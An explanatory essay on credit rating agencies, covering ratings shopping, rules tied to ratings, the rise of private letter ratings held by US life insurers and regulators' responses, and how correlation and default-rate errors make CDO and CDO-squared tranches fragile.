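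Overall, tranches with more ratings were downgraded more often. About 13% of those with one rating were downgraded, compared with 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. This may be because investors insisted on more ratings for the most complicated securities, which were also the most likely to fail. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same type and year, those with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, as the theory predicts. Among tranches first rated AAA, those with one rating were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. Tranches rated only by S&P were the most likely of all to be downgraded, although this did not hold among the AAA tranches.

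An issuer might choose an agency for its method. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries did not tend to fail together, which made the pools look safer and helped issuers get the grades they wanted. When S&P changed its criteria in December 2005, it warned that it might change its ratings on tranches from 18 deals. S&P alone had rated 14 of the deals, which Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura Securities, took as a probable sign that issuers had shopped for ratings.

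Still, only about 6% of the tranches in the main sample had a single rating, while more than 80% had two or three. Tranches with one rating accounted for less than 5% of the downgrades. Even if shopping caused every one of those, more than 95% of all downgrades would need another explanation.

S&P and Fitch also gave the same initial grade to 81% of the tranches they both rated, which leaves less room for ratings shopping. But the figure may overstate their agreement, because an issuer could have dropped an agency that planned to give a lower grade.

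Two matching grades can also both be too high. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that if an issuer can threaten to use only one agency, both may adopt lenient standards to keep its business. The issuer's ability to choose would then do harm even if it paid for two ratings. But Benmelech and Dlugosz give more weight to another explanation, that the agencies may have agreed because their models contained the same mistake.

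### Changing who pays

The most obvious reform is to make investors pay again. This would weaken the seller's influence, and some indirect evidence supports it. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors. But analysts also make short-term predictions, so their customers find out much sooner whether they were right.

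Copying is even easier now than it was in the 1970s, so an agency that relied on subscribers would struggle to keep its ratings from spreading. Investors do not always want accurate ratings either, since a fund that owns a bond may dislike a downgrade that lowers the reported value of its holdings. Private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the paying party and selected others, have the same weakness, because an insurer that pays for one may also benefit from a high grade.

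Another approach lets issuers keep paying but takes away their choice of agency. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, required the SEC to study a system in which a board would choose the agency for the first rating of a pooled security. An agency could then be strict without losing the job to a competitor, and a small agency would have a chance to build a record. But Jeon and Lovo warn that issuers could still shop for additional ratings, which the board would not control. Mathis and colleagues advocate a "platform-pays" model, which would also end direct payment from issuer to agency.

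Regulators could also tie an agency's fees to the accuracy of its ratings. An agency might receive half its fee at once and the rest after five years, if defaults stayed within the expected range. This might catch an agency that is too generous every year. But if an agency's grades failed only in a crash, and a crash came one year in twenty, it would still collect its full fee in about 77% of five-year periods. A longer delay would catch more mistakes, but the managers who made them might have left by then.

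Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022) report in *Credit Ratings and Market Information* that when the government first tried to enforce the tougher standard, the agencies withdrew their ratings from securities backed by pooled loans, the market froze, and the SEC postponed enforcement indefinitely. The market's dependence on ratings weakens the threat to punish agencies for bad ones.

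Piccolo and Shapiro propose relying more on market prices. In their model, an agency rates a borrower's debt, and a speculator decides how much to spend on investigating it. She then trades contracts that pay out if the borrower defaults. If she discovers that the rating is too high, her trades raise the price of these contracts, and other investors can see that something may be wrong long before any default. Because the agency knows this, it takes more care with its ratings.

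However, better ratings leave speculators fewer mistakes to profit from, so they have less reason to investigate. Stricter penalties for agencies can therefore improve ratings while weakening the market's check on them. Piccolo and Shapiro suggest that policies to make prices more informative, such as publishing more details of trades, could avoid this problem in markets where agencies do too little research.

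Some evidence supports them. After a system called TRACE began to publish trades in American corporate bonds, downgrades became better at predicting defaults. In India, unlisted companies had higher ratings than listed ones, and their ratings predicted later defaults less well. But Piccolo and Shapiro also cite research in which bond prices became less informative when more trades were public, apparently because investors had less to gain from doing their own research.

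Market prices are least likely to help investors judge the securities for which issuers can most easily shop for ratings. Banks sold CDO tranches privately, often to investors who had little reliable information beyond the rating. Griffin and Tang found that yields on new CDOs did not seem to reflect the less favorable assumptions that the rating agency's own surveillance team would soon make.

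## What happens when rules are tied to the rating

Making investors pay for ratings works only if they want accurate ones. An investor who uses a rating to decide whether a bond is safe has good reason to want it to be accurate. But if a rule lets her hold the bond only when it has a certain grade, she may prefer a generous agency, whoever pays it.

### How ratings gained legal force

In 1936, American bank regulators forbade banks to buy speculative bonds and used the rating agencies' manuals to identify them. A bank could no longer buy a bond rated below BBB, even if its own analysts thought it was safe. State insurance regulators also tied some of their rules to ratings.

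Once ratings had legal consequences, regulators had to decide whose ratings counted, since otherwise anyone could set up an agency and sell AAA ratings. In 1975 the SEC began to let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but it accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Moody's, S&P and Fitch received this status at once, and few other agencies gained it over the next 25 years. Other regulators adopted the same category.

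In *Two Thumbs Down for the Credit Rating Agencies* (1999), law professor Frank Partnoy argued that such rules changed what the agencies were selling. He found it paradoxical that the agencies seemed to have impressive reputations, and that most bond issues had several ratings, when investors could learn little from the ratings that they could not already learn from bond prices. His explanation was that an agency sells a "regulatory license", meaning permission to hold a bond or to hold it on better terms.

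Suppose a company wants to borrow $200 million, and everyone agrees that its bonds are slightly too risky for investment grade. If an agency rates them BBB- anyway, banks and many funds can buy them, and the extra demand lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point. The company saves $1 million a year, so a $100,000 rating fee is worth paying even though investors learn nothing new from the rating and don't have to believe it.

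Tying rules to ratings weakens the argument that reputation keeps agencies honest. When rules require a rating, an agency can keep its customers for as long as regulators accept its grades, even if investors no longer trust them.

Partnoy proposed that regulators use credit spreads instead of ratings. A bond's spread is the extra yield it pays over a government bond of similar maturity, and it rises when investors worry more about the borrower. But spreads also jump in a panic, so a bank under this system might need more capital when it was hardest to raise.

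Partnoy's theory explains how an agency could prosper even if its ratings had stopped being informative. It cannot explain all of the demand for ratings, because the railroad ratings of 1909 influenced investors without legal backing.

### What Dodd-Frank removed

Coffee (2011) wrote in *Ratings Reform* that few disinterested observers doubted that inflated ratings had helped worsen the 2008 crisis. By then, Congress had accepted much of the case against official reliance on credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act required each federal agency to find the references to credit ratings in its rules and replace them with another standard of creditworthiness.

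Some economists worried that investors would end up with less information. Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011), in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*, describe how investors and issuers might each leave the expense of ratings to the other. Investors may not buy ratings, because prices partly reveal what other investors know, and issuers may not pay if they expect investors to. In a later version of the paper, Veldkamp and Kurlat (2016) conclude that the problem depends on how many people might buy the asset. With few buyers, each bears a lot of risk and will pay much more for an asset she understands, so the issuer has a strong reason to get it rated. The model also predicts that a market with many buyers will produce the information by itself, so a rule requiring ratings is most likely to be useful when the number of buyers is somewhere in between.

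The reform did less than its wording suggested. Partnoy argued in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) that it had failed, that regulators had done less than Congress intended, and that investors still depended on the large agencies. American bank regulators did remove ratings from their capital rules, but the SEC moved more slowly and was still removing references to ratings from its rules in June 2023, thirteen years after the Act. The SEC also continues to register agencies as nationally recognized.

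Dodd-Frank's order applied only to federal agencies, but states regulate insurance in the United States, so ratings still determine how much capital life insurers need. This makes life insurers the best current test of Partnoy's argument.

### How a grade sets an insurer's capital

A life insurer collects money now and promises to pay annuities and death benefits over several decades. It invests the money in the meantime, and long-term bonds make up more than 60% of the industry's assets. State regulators require each insurer to have enough capital of its own to absorb losses on its investments. They coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

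Part of this requirement comes from a capital charge on each bond, the share of its value that the insurer must cover with its own capital. Until 2021, the NAIC sorted bonds into six categories, and a bond rated A- had the same charge as one rated AAA. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper by two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that an insurer could therefore buy the riskier bond and earn more interest without needing more capital.

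The NAIC replaced the six categories with 20, which correspond to notches on the rating scale. The charge on a BB+ bond fell from 4.46% to 3.151%, while the charge on a BB- bond rose from 4.46% to 6.017%. An insurer with $100 million of BB- bonds now needed about $6 million of capital for them instead of $4.5 million, before an adjustment for how diversified its holdings were.

The new system made the riskiest bonds in a category less attractive to buy, but it also increased the reward for an inflated rating. Raising those bonds from BB- to BB+ would not have changed the charge under the old system, but would save the insurer nearly $2.9 million of capital under the new one.

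Most insurers faced higher charges overall. Drexler and Polacek applied the new charges to the bonds that insurers with at least $1 billion of assets held at the end of 2017. The average charge rose from 1.14% to 1.32% for the tenth of insurers that lost the least, and from 1.23% to 1.60% for the tenth that lost the most. Insurers had known the planned charges since 2017, so they had several years to prepare.

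### The growth of private letter ratings

An insurer that wants a lower capital charge can sell risky bonds and buy safer ones, but it will then earn less interest. It can also look for a better grade on bonds of the same risk. A private letter rating carries the same capital charge as a public rating of the same grade, and it makes this easier to do unnoticed because outsiders cannot compare the grade with the bond's price or later performance.

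US life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, according to *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. The share of insurers' bond portfolios with private ratings rose from 1.5% to 12% over the same period, Institutional Investor reports. Drexler and Polacek give almost the same total for 2025, $478 billion, and put it at 8% of general account assets, which include investments other than bonds.

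Insurers and the firms that arrange these deals say they use private ratings to protect confidential information. This is plausible, since a company that borrows privately may not want competitors to read about its finances. But confidentiality does not explain why insurers would have more to keep secret after a change in capital charges.

Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, issue about 86% of life insurers' private letter ratings, while the three largest agencies issue about 95% of all outstanding ratings by recognized agencies. These figures come from investment writer Larry Swedroe's summary of the Columbia study *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*.

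Stenlund (2026) reports in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* that Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 ratings of private deals in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is about 128 per analyst, or roughly one every two working days. At that pace, analysts could update simple ratings but would have little time for a new and complicated deal. Sean Egan, the firm's founder, defends its work and compares the firm to Tesla.

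### Whether a private grade means the same as a public one

If private and public ratings were equally accurate, bonds with the same grade should perform about equally well. Li, Oh and Ricciardi tested this using the filings of 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025. They counted impairments, which are write-downs an insurer must record when it no longer considers a credit loss temporary. According to Swedroe, privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired within a year as publicly rated bonds with the same grade.

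The gap was wider between bonds from the same issuer, especially for speculative-grade debt, where the impairment rate was 4 to 7 percentage points higher on privately rated bonds. Agencies were also slower to lower their private grades. About 3.5% of bonds were downgraded in an average year, but the rate for privately rated bonds was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower than for public bonds with the same grade.

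KBRA, which has a large business in private ratings, published a reply the day after the press reported the study. In it, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that an impairment is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the main test counts a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions. The first objection is fair, since a bond can default without an impairment in the same period, or be impaired and never default. The second is weaker, because Li and his coauthors also measured the size of the losses. When privately rated bonds were impaired, the loss was 6 to 11 percentage points larger than on comparable public bonds, against an average of about 19%.

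Drexler and Polacek found a similar overall result using a different measure. They studied bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, and counted a bond as defaulted if an insurer later reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, equivalent to a rating of CC to D. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43% of privately rated ones defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of publicly rated ones. After adjusting for characteristics such as maturity and type of debt, they found that the default rate across all grades was half a percentage point higher for privately rated bonds.

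Drexler and Polacek use S&P's default records to convert this gap into notches. Over three years, about 0.5% of borrowers rated BBB default, compared with about 1.2% of those rated BBB-, so a gap of half a percentage point is close to one notch. For the safer half of the bonds, those rated around BBB+ or higher, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, which they equate to three notches.

These conversions are approximate, because default rates don't rise evenly from one notch to the next. About 0.2% of borrowers rated A default within three years, so adding half a percentage point to that rate would put them more than three notches lower, between BBB and BBB-. The same difference in default rates can look like a small or a large amount of inflation, depending on where on the scale it occurs.

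The studies also disagree about which bonds have inflated ratings. Li, Oh and Ricciardi found the strongest evidence of inflation in speculative-grade bonds. Drexler and Polacek found almost no difference in the riskier half of their sample, and publicly rated speculative-grade bonds defaulted slightly more often than privately rated ones, at 0.87% a year against 0.80%.

Their different measures may explain some of this, since an insurer can write down a bond long before it reaches the lowest category. Chance may also explain some of it, because Drexler and Polacek's investment-grade result is based on 34 defaults among privately rated bonds and 53 among publicly rated ones. They counted bonds rather than borrowers, so one failed company with several bonds could noticeably change the rates.

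KBRA also reasonably points out that the Columbia data do not identify the agency behind each rating, so one careless agency could have caused most of the gap while the others graded accurately. KBRA objects, too, to the study's use of employment records, which showed that analysts at the agencies most active in private ratings had less experience and fewer advanced degrees than those at the largest agencies. The study does not connect these differences to the accuracy of the ratings, and the large agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before 2008.

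Together, the two studies provide good evidence that private ratings have been less reliable on average, but poor evidence about how unreliable any particular grade or agency is. Drexler and Polacek's is a working paper, and Bloomberg's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) noted that the Columbia study had not yet been peer reviewed. Both also cover years without a long recession. The Royal Gazette reports that loss rates on the privately rated bonds were below 1%, although higher than their grades implied. Neither study could have measured how much less reliable private ratings might be in bad years.

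### What the buyers already knew

Drexler and Polacek compared spreads on about 57,000 securities that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that privately rated bonds paid 126 basis points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. That is slightly more than the usual difference between public bonds rated A- and BBB-, three notches apart. If insurers had believed the private grades, they should have accepted the same yields on both. On $100 million of privately rated bonds, an insurer would earn an extra $1.26 million a year with no increase in its capital charge.

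The average combines types of debt with very different gaps. The gap was 222 basis points for publicly issued corporate bonds with private ratings, but these made up only about one in six of the privately rated securities. It was 59 basis points for privately placed corporate bonds, which made up about half. It was 16 basis points for privately placed securities backed by pooled loans, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

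Bond spreads also reflected default risk better than private ratings did. Drexler and Polacek found that privately rated bonds defaulted more often than other bonds with the same rating, but the difference almost disappeared among bonds with the same spread. Investors had apparently recognized the additional risk that the ratings missed and demanded a higher yield for it.

This fits Partnoy's argument well. The buyers seem to have known the grade was too high, because they priced the bonds as riskier than it implied, but the grade still reduced the capital they needed. Drexler and Polacek conclude that inflated ratings are mainly a problem for regulators, not for the pricing of bonds. Policyholders are also exposed, because they rely on the insurer's capital and cannot easily see how risky its bonds are.

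Part of the extra yield compensates investors for the risk that a bond will be hard to sell, which a credit rating does not cover. Drexler and Polacek therefore examined about 160,000 sales of bonds by life insurers. They estimated that if insurers sold their entire holding of a bond, a private rating would make its spread widen by 36 basis points more. The difference between the spread at purchase and at sale added another 11 basis points, but this was not statistically significant.

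Together, these effects account for 47 of the 126 basis points, a little over a third. One notch of extra default risk, measured by the usual difference between BBB and BBB-, accounts for another 57. The remaining 22 are unexplained, and the split is rough. Most sales involve only part of the holding and would move the price less. But insurers that need cash tend to sell their most liquid bonds first, so the data may understate how hard the others are to sell.

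If a bond's price falls by 7% when its yield rises by one percentage point, an extra 47 basis points of yield would reduce the price by about 3.3%. An insurer selling $100 million of such bonds would lose an extra $3.3 million. It may also have trouble finding a buyer. Securities dealers, which can buy a large block and hold it until other buyers appear, were involved in 76% of sales of publicly issued corporate bonds with public ratings, but only 21% of sales of those with private ratings.

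Drexler and Polacek suggest that secrecy may make the bonds harder to sell. A buyer who cannot see the rating, or does not trust it, has to study the borrower from scratch. If so, private ratings cause some of the illiquidity through secrecy rather than through rating inflation.

### Why insurers chose private ratings

Insurers said they used private ratings to keep information confidential. The change in capital charges offers a way to test this. If confidentiality was their only motive, the insurers facing the largest increases in charges should not have adopted private ratings faster than the rest.

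Drexler and Polacek found that, among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those facing larger increases in capital charges held a larger share of their assets in privately rated bonds. The effect appeared as early as 2018, after insurers learned of the planned charges, and peaked in 2021. In 2022, each additional percentage point in an insurer's average capital charge was associated with about nine more percentage points of its assets in privately rated bonds. But the increases in charges were small. The increase for the most affected tenth of insurers was only 0.2 percentage points greater than for the least affected tenth, which implies a difference of about 1.8 percentage points in the share of assets held in these bonds.

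The rule change therefore probably caused some of the growth, but it is hard to attribute all of the growth to it. Private equity ownership was associated with a larger difference, nearly five percentage points among large insurers in 2022. Private equity firms often manage private loans themselves and have reasons to put them in an insurer's portfolio whatever the capital charge.

By 2025, the effect of the new charges had disappeared. Drexler and Polacek suggest that closer supervision made inflated grades harder to get. But total holdings of privately rated bonds were still growing, so it is also possible that the insurers less affected by the change had caught up with the others.

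The Columbia researchers found more direct evidence that insurers looked for better grades. The NAIC's valuation office grades bonds that lack an acceptable agency rating. When a bond moved from that office to a private rating, its grade was more than four times as likely to rise as to fall. When a bond moved to a public rating, rises and falls were about equally common. Rating shopping would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that every upgrade was wrong, because an insurer may seek a private rating mainly when it expects a better result.

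Li, Oh and Ricciardi argue that private ratings are less accurate because investors cannot compare them with prices or hold the agencies responsible for mistakes. They tested this on bonds that had a private rating at one insurer and a public rating at another, and found that the private ratings were as accurate as the public ones. But KBRA points out that the sample is very small, because in any year only 1.7% to 3.4% of privately rated bonds also had a public rating. These bonds may also be simpler or better documented than the others, which would make any rating of them more accurate.

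### How much capital might be missing

Li, Oh and Ricciardi estimated that if regulators had treated every privately rated bond as two notches worse than its grade, insurers' required capital would have been $4.5 billion higher on average in each year from 2021 to 2025. Swedroe's account also gives a cumulative shortfall of $22.6 billion over the five years. That total is misleading because insurers maintain required capital rather than paying it anew each year, so adding up the years counts much of the same gap five times.

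KBRA's strongest argument is that this gap is small. Cox and colleagues put it at about $4 billion, or about 0.5% of the roughly $753 billion of capital that American life insurers had in 2024. The industry's capital would fall from 868% of the regulatory minimum to 830%, which would hardly threaten insurers.

The comparison is correct for the industry as a whole, but it depends on the choice of denominator. KBRA's figures imply a regulatory minimum of about $87 billion, and $4 billion is nearly 5% of that. An average is also a poor guide to the insurers with the greatest exposure. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* puts the privately rated share of assets at 36% for Everlake, 28% for NZC Capital and 24% for Athene, compared with 12% for the industry.

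KBRA also objects that the researchers applied the two-notch reduction to all private ratings, although their best evidence came from speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about a tenth of the total. This was a serious weakness in June. In September, Drexler and Polacek published some evidence of inflated ratings among safer bonds. But their results do not confirm the $4.5 billion figure, because they found little inflation in the bonds where the Columbia study found most of it.

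Even a problem confined to speculative-grade bonds could matter, because those bonds have higher capital charges. Suppose a tenth of the private holdings, about $48 billion, were rated BB+ but deserved BB-. The missing capital would be about $1.4 billion, roughly a third of KBRA's figure for all privately rated bonds.

A less convincing part of the reply compares the study with a stress test by Fitch. Fitch considered what would happen if agencies suddenly cut every private letter rating by one to three notches, and called those scenarios extremely severe and unlikely. Li, Oh and Ricciardi asked instead whether the ratings had been too high from the start. Many of the ratings could be wrong even if the agencies are very unlikely to correct them all at once.

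The evidence suggests that some American life insurers have less protection than their reported capital implies, though not that private ratings have brought insurers as a group close to failure. The industry average cannot show which insurers are less protected.

### How insurance regulators responded

The NAIC first asked insurers for more information. From the end of 2019, they had to provide proof of each private rating on newer bonds and update it at least once a year. From 2022, they also had to submit the agency's report explaining the grade. Since 2024, an insurer that cannot provide the report has had to treat the bond as CCC-rated, with a capital charge of 23.8%, or $23.8 million on a $100 million bond.

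In 2025 an NAIC task force proposed stricter standards for these reports. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains that insurers would have to submit one within 90 days of any rating action. If the report was missing or inadequate, the NAIC's valuation office would make its own assessment of the bond.

More disclosure makes the agencies' reasoning easier to check, but someone still has to check it. According to the Columbia study, the number of privately rated securities for the valuation office to review has grown more than tenfold since 2018, while its number of analysts has barely changed. The number of reviews it failed to finish by its year-end deadline rose from about 800 to more than 2,000.

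Since January 1, 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have also been able to contest a rating they do not consider a reasonable assessment of the risk. They can compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar bonds, check whether the bond yields more than others with the same grade, or have the valuation office make its own assessment.

The last test brings back part of Partnoy's idea of using market prices. It should work especially well for the publicly issued bonds on which Drexler and Polacek found a gap of 222 basis points. But a high yield can also reflect illiquidity, so regulators who treated all of it as default risk would overestimate rating inflation. Yields on privately placed bonds may also be less reliable, because so few buyers help set them.

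The industry objected to this power before it took effect. It warned in 2023 that challenging one security's rating because of the agency's method could cast doubt on every similar security and leave insurers unsure how much capital they needed. ICLE, a law and economics research group, argues that overly strict rules could keep insurers out of useful investments without making them safer. These are good reasons to publish clear standards for challenges, but weaker reasons to accept a rating when the bond's yield suggests that buyers do not believe it.

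When S&P rates an insurer, it can replace another agency's grade on bonds the insurer holds with its own assessment, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025). This may influence what investors think of the insurer, but it does not change how much capital regulators require.

### The SEC and Egan-Jones

The SEC decides which rating agencies are nationally recognized, though it does not set insurers' capital charges. It registers agencies separately for different types of debt. Egan-Jones is registered for financial institutions, insurance companies and corporate issuers, and in October 2025 it applied to add government securities and securities backed by pooled assets.

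The SEC had barred Egan-Jones before, in 2013, from rating both types of securities as a registered agency for 18 months. This was the first time the SEC had removed an agency's recognized status, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*. In a later settlement, the SEC found that Egan-Jones had rated four such securities in 2017 and 2018 without prominently disclosing that it was not registered to do so.

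On March 23, 2026, the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) opened a formal review of Egan-Jones's new application. Bloomberg's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reported that the SEC questioned whether the firm had enough money and management to produce ratings "with integrity". In a separate order on the same day, the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the rule that an agency may not issue a rating at the request of a client that provided 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year.

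Egan-Jones (2026) responded that the limit makes it harder for small agencies to compete, because one large order can push them over it. It also said that it has fewer conflicts of interest than an agency paid by issuers, because most of its business comes from investors. Both arguments have some merit in general, and Drexler and Polacek cite earlier research in which ratings paid for by investors were more conservative. But an insurer that pays for a private rating may want a high grade as much as an issuer does. An agency would also have reason to avoid disappointing a client that provides a tenth of its revenue, whether that client is an issuer or an investor.

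The SEC rejected Egan-Jones's application on August 12, ruling that it contained inaccurate information about the firm's ratings of asset-backed securities (Corso, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*, 2026). Because the ruling was about the application, we cannot tell from it whether the firm's private ratings are inflated. The SEC has also been investigating whether commercial interests improperly influenced the firm's ratings, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025).

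Egan-Jones (2026) said in response to the ruling that it expected to resolve the SEC's concerns, and that its three existing registrations and its NAIC recognition remained in place. Life insurers can therefore still use its private letter ratings of corporate debt to set their capital charges, unless insurance regulators contest those ratings.

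## How small errors in a rating model become large ones

A rating agency with no financial incentive to inflate its ratings can still get them wrong if its model is wrong. This danger is greatest with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt whose payments an issuer sells in tranches. A small mistake about the loans that would hardly matter to someone who owned them directly can make a very risky tranche look nearly riskless.

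### Two loans

Suppose a bank pools two loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, and otherwise repaying $1. The bank sells two tranches that promise $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the loans default independently, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (0.1 × 0.1), so it is ten times less likely to fail than either loan is to default.

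That figure depends on the default correlation, written here as ρ. It is 0 if the loans default independently and 1 if they always default together. When both loans have the same chance of default, *p*:

P(both default) = *p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, the last part of the formula is 9%, so a correlation of 0.2 adds 1.8 percentage points to the senior tranche's risk.

| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
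|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The expected loss on the whole pool is 20 cents in every row. Correlation only determines how the tranches share it. If investors assume the correlation is 0 when it is 0.2, someone who owns both loans will still calculate the right expected loss, but someone who buys the senior tranche will underestimate theirs by almost two-thirds.

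Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use this example to explain why CDOs were a new kind of problem for the rating agencies. The agencies' expertise was in rating single borrowers, and an analyst who rates one company's bond doesn't need to know which other companies would fail at the same time.

A bank can make more safe debt by pooling more loans. With three independent loans and three tranches, the top tranche fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the bottom one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the pool is safer than the loans. The bank can also reuse the junior tranches. If it takes two junior tranches, each backed by a separate pair of loans and each with a 19% chance of failing, and pools and divides them in the same way, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6% of the time. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

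### A hundred loans

Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and one tranche fails if ten or more of them default. If the loans are independent, the tranche's chance of failing is about 2.8%. If the true default rate is 6% instead, the chance is about 7.8%.

The bank then collects 100 of these tranches, each from a different pool, and builds a second CDO with a tranche that fails if ten or more of them fail. This new tranche has about a 0.05% chance of failing at a default rate of 5%, but about a 25% chance at 6%. The chance rises so sharply because the average number of failures among the 100 tranches rises from 2.8 to 7.8, which is much closer to ten.

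The 100-loan pool comes from Robert Pozen's book *Too Big to Save*. The economist Alex Tabarrok repeated the example on his blog, and Waldmann objected in *Find the Mistake* that the 2.8% figure is correct only if the loans default independently, which Tabarrok had not said. Waldmann also argued that the example exaggerates the importance of small errors in the default rate, because only a narrow band of tranches is so sensitive to them. The same calculation for tranches that fail at eight or twelve defaults supports this argument.

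| The first tranche fails at | Its risk if 5% / 6% of loans default | Risk of a second CDO's tranche that fails if ten of 100 such tranches do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 defaults | 13% / 25% | 84% / almost 100% |
| 10 defaults | 2.8% / 7.8% | 0.05% / 25% |
| 12 defaults | 0.4% / 1.7% | below 0.01% / below 0.01% |

The assumption of independence is a much more serious problem, because many borrowers can get into trouble for the same reason. Suppose that nine times out of ten house prices rise and 3% of the loans default, and that one time in ten prices fall and 23% default. The average default rate is still 5%, but the tranche that fails at ten defaults now has about a 10% chance of failing, because it almost certainly fails whenever house prices fall.

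The second CDO's tranche also has about a 10% chance of failing, instead of 0.05%. When house prices fall, nearly all of the tranches in its pool fail at once, so the second round of pooling adds no protection. The default correlation between any two loans in this example is less than 0.08, which an analyst could easily dismiss, but it makes the second CDO's tranche about 200 times as likely to fail.

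### Testing larger pools

Coval and colleagues tested more realistic CDOs with a simplified version of the model the agencies used. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, which would earn it a BB+ rating, just below investment grade. A bond that defaulted still paid back half its face value.

The junior tranche of each pool absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, and a middle tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%. The senior tranche, which made up the other 88% of the CDO, lost nothing unless more than 24 of the 100 bonds defaulted. The senior tranche was rated AAA, the highest possible rating, and the middle tranche was rated BBB-. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided that pool at the same points. The new middle and senior tranches, which together made up 94% of the new CDO, were both rated AAA even though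 the CDO was made entirely of BBB- debt.

The senior tranches of the original CDOs were fairly robust to errors in estimated default risk. If each bond's chance of default was really 10% instead of 5%, their expected payoff fell by only 0.01%, although their rating still dropped into the A range. Investment-grade ratings leave little room for error. In the data behind Fitch's CDO model, ten grades cover annual default rates from 0.02% for AAA bonds to 0.75% for BBB- bonds.

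The CDO-squared was much more fragile. Its middle tranche dropped from AAA to the BBB range when the bonds' chance of default rose to 7.5%, even though the bonds themselves would still have been rated in the BB range. At 10%, the tranche lost half its expected payoff and no longer qualified for any rating. Raising the correlation between bonds in the same pool from 0.20 to 0.60 cut its expected payoff by 25%.

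These correlations are on a different scale from those in the two-loan formula. In the agencies' type of model, each borrower has a hidden variable, roughly its financial health, and defaults if the variable falls too low. The correlation describes how these variables move together. Coval and colleagues report default rates for their starting case that fit a default correlation of only about 0.01 on the two-loan scale. They also assumed that bonds in different pools default independently, which favours the CDO-squared.

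Their results partly answer Waldmann's objection. The CDO-squared's senior tranche, which made up 88% of its value, kept its AAA rating when the chance of default was 10% but fell to the B range at 12.5%. Large errors can therefore endanger nearly all of the debt, even if small ones may endanger only a thin slice.

By 2006, many CDOs resembled the fragile kind. Coval and colleagues cite Moody's figures showing that CDOs backed by other pooled securities grew from 2.6% of the total value in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Many of them held middle tranches of subprime mortgage securities. An index of 20 such tranches, all rated BBB and based on mortgages from early 2007, fell from about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

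### Data from calm years

Agencies estimated default rates and correlations from past lending, but subprime mortgages had little history. New subprime lending grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans were recent, and house prices had risen for most of the time those loans had existed.

In the example above, an analyst with data only from years of rising prices would find that 3% of loans default each year and would see no sign that they default together. She would therefore estimate that the tranche has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, when the true figure is 10%. Her limited data make her estimates of both the default rate and the correlation too low.

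Kojucharov, Martin and colleagues (2008), in *The Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, modeled investors who use default rates to judge how much shocks common to all borrowers matter. Low and stable default rates from 2002 to 2005 convinced these investors that such shocks mattered little. When defaults jumped in late 2006, they abandoned that belief and the market collapsed abruptly. If the model is right, investors could have made a terrible mistake while responding sensibly to the evidence they had.

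Backtests, the usual check on a risk model, are a poor safeguard here. A backtest compares a model's forecasts with what has already happened. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, modellers change a model that does badly in a backtest, so the final version is certain to fit the past. If house prices never fell in the test period, a model that doesn't account for falling prices can pass easily.

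### House prices

Some analysts left the possibility of falling house prices out of their models. Coval and colleagues quote Robert Rodriguez, head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, about a conference call that Fitch held in March 2007. His colleague asked what drove Fitch's model of subprime securities. Fitch's staff named borrowers' credit scores and house prices, which they assumed would keep rising at a low or mid single-digit rate, as they had for 50 years.

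The colleague asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, and Fitch's staff replied that the model would start to break down. They said that if prices fell by 1% to 2% for a long time, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This is one investor's account of the call, but he gave it in a speech that June, before most of the losses, so hindsight had little influence on it.

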